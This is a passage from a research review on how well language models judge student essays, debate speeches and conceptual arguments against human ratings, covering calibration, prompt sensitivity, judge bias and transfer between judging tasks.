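The models' average error was 8.3 points out of 100 at Manchester Metropolitan and 5.2 at Cambridge, and little of this gap came from differences in the mix of marks the universities award. All three models were most accurate on work in the low 60s, so their average error would be lower at a university that gives many such marks. Corsi and colleagues calculated what the error would have been with the same mix at both universities, and found that the mix explained only about 0.4 points of the gap. Even among assignments with marks in the 60s, the error at Manchester Metropolitan was more than twice as large as at Cambridge.

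The remaining gap could come from the models or from the marks. If markers at Manchester Metropolitan were less consistent, any judge would look worse there, but each assignment had only one final mark, so their consistency can't be checked.

In *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), scorers of French certification essays did better on a separate collection than on the one that supplied their training essays, and they equalled or beat individual human raters on every measure. At least some of the improvement came from the reference scores, which were based on many more raters per essay in the separate collection and so had much less random error. The result is still encouraging for transfer, because scorers that had learned only the original raters' quirks would not have agreed with these more reliable scores.

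### From one overall score to separate traits

Trait scores are often harder to match than holistic scores. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* compares five prompted models on three datasets. ASAP 2.0 has holistic scores, ELLIPSE has six traits, and DREsS, a collection of essays by students of English as a foreign language, has content, organization and language. Llama 3.1 70B was the best model on all three. It reached a QWK of 0.60 on ASAP 2.0, but with its better prompt it averaged only 0.41 on DREsS and 0.32 on ELLIPSE. The 0.60 isn't typical of the models, since OpenAI's two open models stayed at or below 0.30 on ASAP 2.0.

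On ELLIPSE, Llama agreed with human graders much more closely on cohesion than on grammar and conventions. For cohesion, or how well the parts of an essay fit together, its QWK was 0.57 and its scores averaged only 0.12 points below the human scores. For grammar and for conventions such as spelling and punctuation, QWK was about 0.2 and its scores were more than a point too low on a five-point scale. The bias was consistent enough to detect from a sample of five essays.

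The ELLIPSE writers were learning English, and human raters may therefore have forgiven errors that didn't obscure the meaning. The prompt didn't include the writers' age or first language, so the model may have marked them against the standard of a fluent native speaker. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by adding these details to the prompt.

ELLIPSE tests whether a model can score traits with familiar names, while *When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) tests traits that a trained scorer has never encountered. It uses 500 PERSUADE essays that humans rated on six critical-thinking rubrics, two for each of three skills. One skill covers the use of counterarguments and the use of facts rather than opinions. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the rubrics for two skills, then gave it the text of the third skill's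 two rubrics and asked it to score new essays on them.

They measured success with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each score level equal weight, so a scorer can't do well by always choosing the most common level. Llama's macro F1 was 0.22 without fine-tuning and 0.35 with it. When the model was also trained to label general features, such as whether the evidence supports the main claim, the figure rose to 0.40. Training on the other rubrics therefore helped it with the unseen ones, but GPT-5 reached 0.45 when given only the rubric.

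Even GPT-5 matched the human rating exactly only 53% of the time on a five-level scale. A general-purpose model can apply a written criterion without having been trained on it, as an all-purpose judge must, but its scores on these rubrics were still far from the human ones.

### The wording of the prompt

A prompted model's score also depends on the prompt, and a prompting choice that helps on one task can hurt on another. Adding the full rubric improved all five models on ASAP 2.0, but it usually made scoring of the separate traits worse. Llama 3.1 70B's QWK for cohesion fell from 0.57 with only a list of trait names to 0.41 with full descriptions. Long descriptions of six traits may interfere with one another, though this too is a guess.

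Corsi and colleagues studied wording more systematically. They wrote 27 prompts by combining three choices:

- no rubric, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric
- no information about how marks are usually distributed, the usual distribution, or the distribution plus a warning that language models bunch marks in the middle
- marking directly, marking criterion by criterion, or choosing a degree class before choosing a mark

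Each model marked a calibration set of 153 assignments with every prompt. Gemini was the most sensitive to the choice of prompt. Its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives more weight to large errors, ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 points, while GPT's ranged only from 8.8 to 9.5. The full rubric increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 points and made almost no difference to the other two models. The warning about bunching helped none of the models and made Claude slightly worse.

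A prompt that worked well at one university did not reliably work well at another. When Corsi and colleagues ranked the prompts separately for each university, the correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.61 to 0.53, with a median near zero. Some of this variation is noise, since only 27 of the assignments in the comparison came from Cambridge.

*Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, an earlier analysis of the same calibration set by Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, shows that at each university the worst combination of model and prompt had a larger error than giving every student the average mark, while the best combinations had a smaller error. These are the extremes of 81 combinations, picked after the results were in, so they exaggerate the difference a user should expect. They still show that a prompt needs checking against local marks before anyone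 relies on it.

### Wrong order or wrong scale

In these failures, the models may have put the essays in the right order but scored them at the wrong level, like Judge A in the earlier example, or they may have got the order wrong, like Judge B. Rangel and Davalos think the main problem with zero-shot scoring is calibration, meaning how the scores map onto the human scale, rather than the models' capacity. They think a few dozen scored essays can largely correct it.

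The ELLIPSE results fit this view well. Uto's formula can be used to estimate what QWK would be if a fixed amount were added to Llama's scores on each trait to make their average match the human average.

| ELLIPSE trait | Average error | QWK as reported | Estimated QWK after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | −0.48 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Conventions | −1.05 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
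| Grammar | −1.04 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Phraseology | −0.74 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Vocabulary | −0.55 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

Most of the gap between grammar and cohesion disappears after the correction. Llama seems to distinguish levels of grammar nearly as well as levels of cohesion, and it looks far worse at grammar because it grades so harshly. The corrected figures are also close to the average agreement of 0.50 between two human raters on this dataset, although the model has the easier task of matching a consensus score.

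Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Activations as Features*, predicted human scores from models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, rather than using the scores the models write. They gave several small models an ASAP assignment, an essay and an instruction to evaluate it, and recorded the output of each attention head, one of the many components that work in parallel within a model. For each head, they fitted a probe, a simple linear formula that predicts the human score from that output. They fitted the probes on essays from seven of the assignments and tested them on essays from the eighth.

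The best probes on Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, had an average QWK of 0.65 across assignments and traits, and 0.71 for the holistic score. The best earlier scorer in the comparison had 0.60 and 0.68. A formula this simple can work on an unseen assignment only if the activations carry information about quality in a similar form across assignments. With Llama 2 7B, average QWK fell from 0.65 to 0.54 when Chi and colleagues left out the instruction.

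Chi and colleagues' figures are somewhat too high because they chose the best attention head by its performance on the test essays. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so a few will do well by luck, and they warn against concluding that their probes beat the earlier scorers. They also didn't compare the probes with the scores that the same models write when prompted. The experiment therefore shows that the models contain information about essay quality, but not how much of it is lost when they write a score.

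Other results are harder to explain as a problem of scale. On ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B's average score was only 0.05 points below the human average and its scores were spread almost as widely, but its QWK was 0.60. Uto's formula implies a correlation of about 0.61, and shifting or stretching the scores would not raise it. On DREsS, the same model's content scores averaged only 0.18 points above the raters', but its QWK was 0.39. In both cases, the disagreement between the model and the raters was mostly about which essays were better.

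Rangel and Davalos's own experiment points the same way. They averaged the scores of their three best open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) and used 100 human-scored essays to learn where each human score should begin. This raised QWK only to 0.62, well short of the 0.745 between human raters. What closed the gap was adding the length of the essay. In one run, the fitted formula was

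s = −6.91 + 0.57m + 1.39 ln(w)

where m is the models' average score and w is the number of words. An essay of 610 words that all three models scored 3 gets an s of about 3.7. In that run, a value between 3.43 and 4.08 became a final score of 4, one point below the 5 that the human raters had given.

With length included, the average QWK was 0.76. Length alone reached 0.69, better than any of the open-weight models. Human scores in this dataset correlated with length at 0.73, compared with 0.42 for the typical model's scores. So the raters were responding to length, or to things that go with it, much more than the models were, which is a difference in judgment as well as scale. This doesn't show that the raters were right, since a long essay can be poor, but a model that disagrees with them for a good reason still fails to reproduce their scores.

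Compression, the bunching of scores in the middle, lies somewhere between the two problems. In Corsi and colleagues' data, a 10-point difference between two human marks shrank to 2.5 to 3 points in the models' marks. The models marked first-class work about 12 points too low and work below 50 about 12 points too high. Some compression is sensible when a marker is uncertain. If it can't tell whether an assignment deserves 55 or 75, a mark of 65 keeps the average error down.

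Corsi and colleagues added 3.9 points to each of Claude's marks, which raised its QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and reduced its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread then raised QWK to 0.49, but it also increased the average error to 7.6 points because it enlarged Claude's mistakes along with the real differences. Averaging several models' marks didn't remove the compression. All three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors had been independent.

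Models may be getting better at ordering essays. Rangel and Davalos also tried four of Anthropic's models on 50 of their essays. Without any calibration, Claude Fable 5.1 had a QWK of 0.75 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 0.73, about the same as human raters. The result is promising but needs a larger test, because with so few essays the plausible range for Fable 5.1 is 0.59 to 0.85. Larger and newer models weren't always better. Among the 18 open-weight models, one with 31 billion parameters was statistically tied with the best, which has 744 billion, and several new releases did worse than the versions they replaced.

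On current evidence, premise 2 is fairly safe for new topics within a standardized exam. Elsewhere, a model judge usually needs some locally scored essays before its scores can replace a rater's, and the correction to its scores must also transfer. Rangel and Davalos tested this by fitting their correction formula on six assignments and applying it to a seventh. QWK averaged 0.74 and was at least 0.70 on five of the seven assignments. The formula did worse than the best uncorrected model on essays about limiting car use, which were the longest in the sample and had a different relationship between length and score.

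## Scoring debate speeches

Most essay collections have only one or two human scores per essay. IBM's debate speeches have fifteen ratings each, so random error in the ratings can explain little of any gap between a model judge and the human average. The speeches therefore test premise 2 with less noise, and on a second kind of persuasive prose.

### How IBM collected the ratings

IBM could have evaluated Project Debater by audience vote, the method used at its public debut in February 2019, when it debated champion debater Harish Natarajan on whether to subsidize preschool. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, explain why this is a poor measure of quality. Before the debate, 79% of the audience supported subsidies and 13% opposed them, so Project Debater, arguing for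 subsidies, could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. Votes also depend on personal opinions, and a large impartial audience is hard to assemble for dozens of debates.

They therefore had people rate the text of opening speeches. For each topic, they gathered up to nine speeches, usually including two by human experts, one by Project Debater and one from a summarization program.

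Crowd workers who had done well on earlier rating tasks read the speeches in random order, without knowing their origin, and rated each one as if they were in the audience. The human experts received the highest ratings, with Project Debater fairly close behind and clearly ahead of the other methods. The experts had delivered their speeches aloud, but the raters only read the text, which Slonim and colleagues call a compromise. A speech that works well in a hall may seem loosely organized in writing, so the ratings may understate the quality of the experts' speeches.

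### What 23 models made of the speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models the same question and the same five-point scale. They measured agreement with individual raters by kappa and agreement with the average rating by tau. Both rose with model size and jumped at about 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Some of the larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen-72B, agreed with individual raters at least as well as the raters agreed with one another.

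Asking the models to reason step by step before giving a score made only a small difference, and it helped mainly the stronger ones.

These results support premise 2, but the mix of speeches makes the ranking task easier than it sounds. The 631 speeches form 198,765 pairs, of which only 11,476 (about 6%) compare two human experts. A judge could therefore get a respectable tau by recognizing that GPT-2 is worse than an expert, even if it were very bad at choosing between two experts, which is the skill that matters when all the speakers are capable.

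### Why good rankings came with low scores

The stronger models tended to score low, which left Llama-3.1-70B with a lower kappa than the smaller Llama model. This tendency was clear in their ratings of machine-generated speeches. Qwen-72B gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5 on average, almost two points less than the human raters did. Like Judge A in the earlier example, it ranked speeches in roughly the right order but scored them too low.

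In IBM's results, the human raters used an unusually narrow part of the scale, and their average for every source lies between 2.8 and 4.4. Corsi and colleagues found the reverse with undergraduate assignments, where the models bunched their marks in the middle and the human markers spread theirs out.

The wording of the question may partly explain the high ratings. Raters said how far they agreed with a favourable statement, and survey respondents tend to agree with the statements they are given. The raters were also playing the part of an audience, which may be more forgiving than an examiner. Some may also have read quickly. GPT-2 could write fluent sentences but often lost track of its argument over several paragraphs, which a reader who skims can miss. In that case, the models' low scores were better judgments than the human ratings. Nobody has tested these explanations against each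 other.

Sternlicht and colleagues sorted Llama-3.3-70B's explanations for its scores into recurring points, such as that a speech was coherent or had strong arguments. Favourable points were more common for speeches from sources that the model rated highly. The explanations were therefore consistent with the scores, but they don't show how the model reached them, since it could have reached a score in some other way and then written an explanation to fit.

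Adding a fixed amount to every score helped with some of the essay judges but would not work here. Two extra points would bring the GPT-2 speeches in line with human ratings but push many expert speeches past the top of the scale. The correction has to be larger for low scores than for high ones, and fitting it requires speeches that people have rated. Without the correction, a rule such as "accept anything that scores 3 or more" would reject the typical GPT-2 speech based on Qwen-72B's score, even though the speech would pass on human scores.

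### Telling good speakers apart

Tournament debates provide the harder comparison that the IBM collection mostly lacks. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains 32 of them, from competitions such as the World Universities Debating Championship. Four teams give eight speeches of about seven minutes in each debate, and the official judges rank the teams and score each speech from 50 to 100. Tiwari and colleagues gave GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 the transcripts and the championship's judging manual, and asked them to rank the teams and score the speeches in the same way.

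Official scores at this level vary little, with an average of 80.25 and a standard deviation of 2.69. Even so, the models came within five points of the official score only about 70% of the time. Giving every speech 80.25 would have achieved this at least 71% of the time whatever the distribution of scores, and about 94% of the time if the scores follow a bell curve. When ranking the four teams, all three models were off by about one place on average, compared with 1.25 places for a random order.

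Some of this error may come from the official results, since a panel choosing between four good teams might rank them differently on another day. The panels also heard the speeches, while the models read transcripts. The models' scoring errors are easier to fix than their ranking errors, because a few examples would teach a model that tournament scores cluster around 80. Still, the models' team rankings were only slightly better than chance.

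*InspireDebate* (2025) presents a more elaborate scorer that assesses several aspects of a debate. It compares the system with three experienced annotators who rated both sides of 100 debates. The system's correlations with their average ratings were 44% higher than those of Debatrix, an earlier debate scorer. This improvement doesn't show how well the system would score a championship final, especially since a single small Llama model wrote both sides of every debate.

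So premise 2 has good support for speeches that vary widely in quality, but very little for speeches of similar quality. *DebateBench* tested only models from 2024, so its results are poor evidence about current ones. On essays, some of Anthropic's 2026 models agree with the human scores about as well as human raters do.

### Judges that prefer GPT-4.1 to human experts

Sternlicht and colleagues also had five strong judges score opening speeches written by GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. The judges rated these speeches above those of the human experts, so their harsh scoring of GPT-2 was not due to a general bias against machine-written text.

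GPT-4.1 may write better opening speeches. The judges may also overrate them, since models can favour their own writing or writing that resembles it. No people rated the new speeches, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. The judges' earlier agreement with human raters doesn't help much, because human experts are the best source of speeches in the IBM collection. That agreement shows how well the judges order speeches up to the experts' level, but nobody has checked the judges against people on speeches they place above it.

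The five judges could have agreed because they shared a bias. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) reports signs of this in a 2025 debating competition. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote short replies in simulated debates, and the same six models judged replies on whether they gave the right amount of information and were well supported, relevant and clear. Related judges gave correlated scores, with an average correlation of 0.84 between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

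Agreement among the judges did not reliably indicate agreement with the competition's annotators. The judges' average scores placed all six models' replies above those of a simple baseline system, but the annotators ranked the baseline above four of the six models. Much of this conflict comes from the criterion of whether a reply is well supported. The annotators accepted every baseline reply on this criterion, but at most 31% of any model's replies. This suggests that they applied it strictly, in a way the judges' prompt may not have conveyed. Without this criterion, the baseline falls behind four of the six models.

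Automatic evaluators show a similar preference for model writing in opinion essays. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays that contributors had written for debates in the New York Times with thousands of model essays on the same questions. Evaluators designed to match human preferences favoured the model essays. They also favoured the most common arguments, which models often make. Within a debate, 65% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3% of the models' when the prompt contained only the question. A judge that scores texts one at a time cannot detect when different models repeat the same argument.

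### What people think of model debaters

The results were closer in another study where people rated model debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran 100 six-turn written debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five people read each debate without knowing who the debaters were, picked a winner and scored the performances on 11 qualities.

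The model won 51.2% of the time, but 100 debates are too few to distinguish that from an even contest. Its average score placed it sixth among the 21 debaters. It generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most qualities of substance, including evidence, originality and persuasiveness.

This doesn't contradict the judges' preference for GPT-4.1, which is a newer model and had no opponent to answer. But it suggests how that preference could arise without better arguments. If a model's speeches are more polished than the experts' and equally good in content, a judge that gives extra weight to polish will rank the model higher.

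Newer models have beaten elite debaters at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with a person or a model, and rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models used across all the experiments ranged from GPT-4o to 2026 releases such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

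On this evidence, people might well prefer GPT-4.1's speeches too. But the models apparently succeeded because they wrote more, with 294 words per reply to the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants also rated the restricted model's arguments about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted models' arguments.

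The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation predicted most of the difference in persuasion between groups of persuaders (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (R² = 0.75). Participants were barely more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of the partner's claims were false. Human ratings of argument strength may therefore reward the amount of information, whether or not it is true. A fixed speech length limits this, but one speaker can still fit more claims into 600 words than another.

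### Following the structure of a debate

Rating a single speech leaves out much of what a debate judge does, because an argument's standing also depends on what the other side said about it and whether anyone answered that. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can keep track of this, using debates with existing maps of which arguments attack or support which others. From such a map, a method called QuAD (Quantitative Argumentation Debate) calculates a strength between 0 and 1 for every argument.

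Each argument starts with a weight w, which Sanayei and colleagues set at 0.5. Attackers with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on reduce it, and supporters with strengths s₁, s₂ and so on raise it:

attacked: w(1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

supported: 1 − (1 − w)(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

An argument with both attackers and supporters gets the average of the two results. Suppose Ann argues that a town should close its main street to cars. Ben objects that the shops will lose customers, and Cara replies that shops in the next town gained them. Nobody answers Cara, so her argument stays at 0.5. Ben's falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.25, and Ann's is 0.5 × (1 − 0.25), or 0.375. Without Cara's reply, Ann's would have been 0.25. A judge has to follow the argument through two steps to see that Cara has helped Ann.

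The models saw only a numbered list of arguments, in the order people had made them, and had to rank them by strength. Nineteen debates, averaging 13 arguments each, came from Debatepedia, an encyclopedia of arguments for and against various proposals. The rest of the material came from the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments. In the step-by-step versions, the models first listed which arguments they thought attacked or supported others. Sanayei and colleagues scored these lists with F1, which balances the share of listed links that were correct against the share of real links that the model found. The figures are averages for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B.

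| Instruction | Tau, Debatepedia | Tau, *Twelve Angry Men* | F1 for links, Debatepedia | F1 for links, *Twelve Angry Men* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the arguments | 0.09 | 0.08 | – | – |
| Step by step | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, one worked example | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Step by step, three worked examples | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

With the plain instruction, the rankings were close to random. Listing the links first made a large difference, whereas reasoning step by step barely affected the speech ratings. A likely explanation is that a judge can rate a speech from an overall impression, but can't tell from an impression of each argument whether somebody has refuted it. Longer debates were harder to rank. With three worked examples, tau was 0.35 on the shortest act of the play and 0.25 and 0.19 on the longer ones.

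The models also seem to have relied on the order of the conversation, in which a reply often comes soon after the argument it answers. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the arguments but kept the links between them, Llama 3 70B's tau on the Debatepedia debates fell from 0.40 to 0.30 with three worked examples and from 0.20 to 0.04 with none.

QuAD is a questionable standard for a judge, however. Every argument starts at 0.5, so a strong objection and a silly one count the same until somebody replies to them. A judge that reads the text should tell them apart, so part of its disagreement with QuAD may be good judgment. Unanswered arguments also all tie at 0.5, which leaves no correct order for a model to find among them. The links are a fairer test, since it is usually clear which argument answers which, but even the best average, 0.71, leaves many of them missing or wrong.

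Model judges can also miss which side a reply takes. In one exchange that Miyaguchi and Johnston reproduce, a simulated user argues that the Earth is round, and the system, which should have argued against this, agrees and adds evidence. The annotators failed the reply on all four criteria, but all six model judges passed it on all four. The prompt may have caused this error, because the template printed in the paper puts the reply in the place meant for the user's argument as well as in its own. If that isn't a misprint, the judges' prompt didn't include the user's argument.

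Human readers passed a similar check in IBM's evaluation of longer debates. Twenty people per topic read a supporting speech, an opposing speech and a second supporting speech, then rated how well the supporting side did. Slonim and colleagues sometimes replaced the last speech with one Project Debater had produced for a different topic, and the ratings dropped significantly. The same swap would be an easy way to test a model judge if the prompt includes the whole debate.

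## Transfer from one judging task to another

Most developers care about student essays and debate speeches mainly because a model that judges them well may also be able to judge experimental designs or research plans, for which human ratings are scarce. Premise 3 is that this ability does transfer.

Skill at judging essays could carry over to other judging tasks in two ways. Models that judge essays well may also tend to judge other work well, in which case developers can use essays to choose a judge. Training a judge on essays may also make it better at judging other work, which would make essays useful as training data. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the other. For example, a capable model may judge both essays and research plans well because it reads carefully, while training it on more essays may only teach it what essay raters like.

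### Choosing a judge by its results on another task

Researchers can test whether judging ability is general by giving many models several judging tasks and checking whether the same models do well on each. No published study appears to do this with both student essays and debate speeches. Separate studies have tested Llama 3.1 70B on each task. It agreed with essay raters more closely than four other models did, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that it ranked speeches better than the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. But the experiments used different prompts and statistics, and results from a single model can't establish a pattern across models.

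The closest substitute, a report from the research organization RAND called *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), includes essays but no speeches. Five models scored four kinds of text that human experts had already scored: 235 PERSUADE essays, 48 answers to specialist biology questions, 70 logs of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, and several hundred responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench collection. The table gives each model's average error as a fraction of the scale when its prompt contained a plain rubric.

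| Model | Essays | Biology answers | DNA-ordering logs | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| GPT-4o | 0.119 | 0.131 | 0.045 | 0.105 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.041 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.129 | 0.175 | 0.105 | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.136 | 0.263 | 0.060 | 0.133 |

The models rank in nearly the same order on the biology answers, the DNA logs and HarmBench, with rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between these tasks. Their order on essays correlates with the other three at only 0.1 to 0.4. GPT-4.1 is the best judge on those three tasks but comes fourth on essays.

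Five models are too few to prove much, and their errors on the essays are so close that their ranking could be due to chance. The essays may have been too easy to separate these models. That would still make essays a poor test for choosing a judge, because the same models differ by a factor of two or more on the biology answers and the DNA logs.

Dev and colleagues mainly studied grading methods. The simplest method puts the whole rubric in one prompt. The other four have a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, score each required item separately, split the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or use a program to search for the prompt with the lowest error on artificial examples. Each dataset was graded with four of the five methods, with items scored separately for work that had a definite checklist and sub-criteria used for more subjective work. The simplest method had the lowest error,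 or tied for it, in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Three of the five exceptions were on the biology answers, where scoring items separately cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155.

Some of the more elaborate methods transferred very badly. For GPT-4.1, a rewritten rubric gave the lowest error on essays (0.131) but raised the error on HarmBench from 0.098 to 0.436. For GPT-4.1 mini, the automatic search made almost no difference on HarmBench but raised the error on essays from 0.128 to 0.319. Dev and colleagues suspect that the search fitted the prompt too closely to the artificial examples. A developer who picked a method by its results on one task could have ended up with a very poor judge for another.

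Even within argumentation, the ability to judge quality may be somewhat separate from other skills. The 46 tasks in *ArgBench* include finding the arguments in a text, recognizing the perspectives they take, analysing their reasoning and assessing their quality. Eleven models attempted all the tasks, given only a description of each. Across these models, average scores for the first three skills correlate with one another at 0.81 to 0.92, but scores for assessing quality correlate with them at only 0.43 to 0.61. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, was the worst of the 11 models at the first three skills and the fourth best at assessing quality.

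Noise in the human labels could explain part of this. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) had 12 open-weight models choose the better of two short arguments. The best model's agreement with the human choices reached a kappa of only 0.49. Only one crowd worker judged each pair, so we don't know how closely a second person would have agreed with those choices.

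### Judging philosophical and strategic arguments

Student essays also differ from the work that oversight researchers most want to judge. Much of philosophy and AI safety strategy consists of arguments about questions that have no accessible answer and no agreed method for finding one. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call these conceptual questions. Without answers to check against, they rate arguments instead of conclusions in their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). Philosophers can often agree that a particular objection to utilitarianism fails, even if they never agree on whether utilitarianism is right.

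Each item in LMCA pairs a text arguing for a position with a critique of it. The version in the 2025 paper has 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, on subjects such as decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half the critiques.

The rubric has seven ratings, each from 0 to 1. Centrality is the share of the position that would collapse if the claims under attack were false. Strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. Suppose a text argues that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z, so Z has a 75% chance. If X is false, the chance of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the chance of X, its strength is 1/2 and the product is 1/6, which matches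 the fall in the chance of Z from 75% to 62.5%.

Four more ratings cover whether the critique's claims are correct, whether its meaning is clear, how much of it is irrelevant and whether it sticks to a single issue. A final, overall rating starts from the product of centrality and strength and goes up or down for things like insight and mistakes.

One item shows how a plausible critique can be worthless. The position is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the second premise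 hides a moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1.

Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so a model's result on LMCA mostly measures agreement with one person. To check how far other people would agree, four to six raters scored 52 critiques independently and then discussed them for seven or eight hours. Many of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts. Most shrank to 0.3 or less after the discussion, and only three stayed large. Caspar Oesterheld also rated 209 of the critiques. On a measure that combines the rubric's parts, Oesterheld's ratings of these critiques differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

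Cooper and colleagues compare models mainly by ranking error. A judge that puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order gets a penalty equal to the gap between their expert ratings, so ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one is penalized much more than swapping two similar ones. GPT-5 had an average penalty of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models from the same company generally did better, which suggests that judging these arguments draws on general ability. But Rangel and Davalos found that newer and larger models weren't always better at grading essays.

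LMCA's creators point out that a judge could do well on the test just by recognizing who wrote a critique. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong.

Letting the 2025 models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train models to reason mainly on mathematics and programming problems, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. The benefit may carry over better in newer models. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later experiment with LMCA, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error from 0.065 to 0.050.

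The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings, in the August 2026 release (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score for this release is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The estimated ceiling is about 85 because the human ratings are noisy.

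The Conceptual Reasoning Index is 60% LMCA, 20% a test of whether a model's answers to conceptual questions are logically consistent, and 20% multiple-choice questions about decision theory. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. Because neither of the other two parts can exceed 100, Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA. Cooper and colleagues describe the best LMCA scores as still well below the ceiling and loosely expect models to start reaching it in about a year.

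### How to test whether training transfers

To settle whether training on one task helps with another, researchers could fill in a table. Each row would be a task on which they train a judge, such as essays, speeches, LMCA critiques or solutions to mathematics problems. Each column would be one of the same tasks, now used as a test. An extra row would show the model before any training. If S(A, B) is the score on task B after training on task A, and S(0, B) is the score on B with no training, then

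share transferred = [S(A, B) − S(0, B)] / [S(B, B) − S(0, B)]

Suppose an untrained judge picks the better of two research plans 60% of the time. Training it on research plans raises this to 80%, and training it on essays instead raises it to 70%. Transfer from essays then gives half the benefit of direct training.

The comparison is fair only if every row uses the same starting model and the same number of training examples. The table also needs a row for training on unrelated material in the same format, because a model may improve just by learning to answer in the right form. Nobody has filled in such a table for essays, speeches and other work, but several studies supply parts of one.

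### Training a judge of conceptual arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment on the table's diagonal, where the training task and the test are the same. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model. It was prompted to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9, and the score it gave was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it assigned to each. Training taught it to put most of the probability near the expert's rating. This method needs only the ratings, whereas training a judge to reason well would also need examples of good reasoning, which take experts much longer to write.

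The trained judge made smaller ranking errors than the untrained one on critiques it had not seen, in five different train-test splits. After training on only a few hundred critiques, it closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8 on average.

Much of the improvement was on critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless (rated 0.1 or less). In one test set, the untrained model gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques in this group and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. A judge could also avoid such high scores by marking everything down, but that wouldn't reduce its ranking error.

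The untrained model may have been impressed by the fluent, confident style of model-written critiques. Another possible explanation is that the worthless model-written critiques in LMCA are unusually deceptive. This is likely because its creators used model judges to select model-written critiques, including some that the judges had wrongly rated highly. The test set is also small, with 58 worthless critiques by models and 42 by people.

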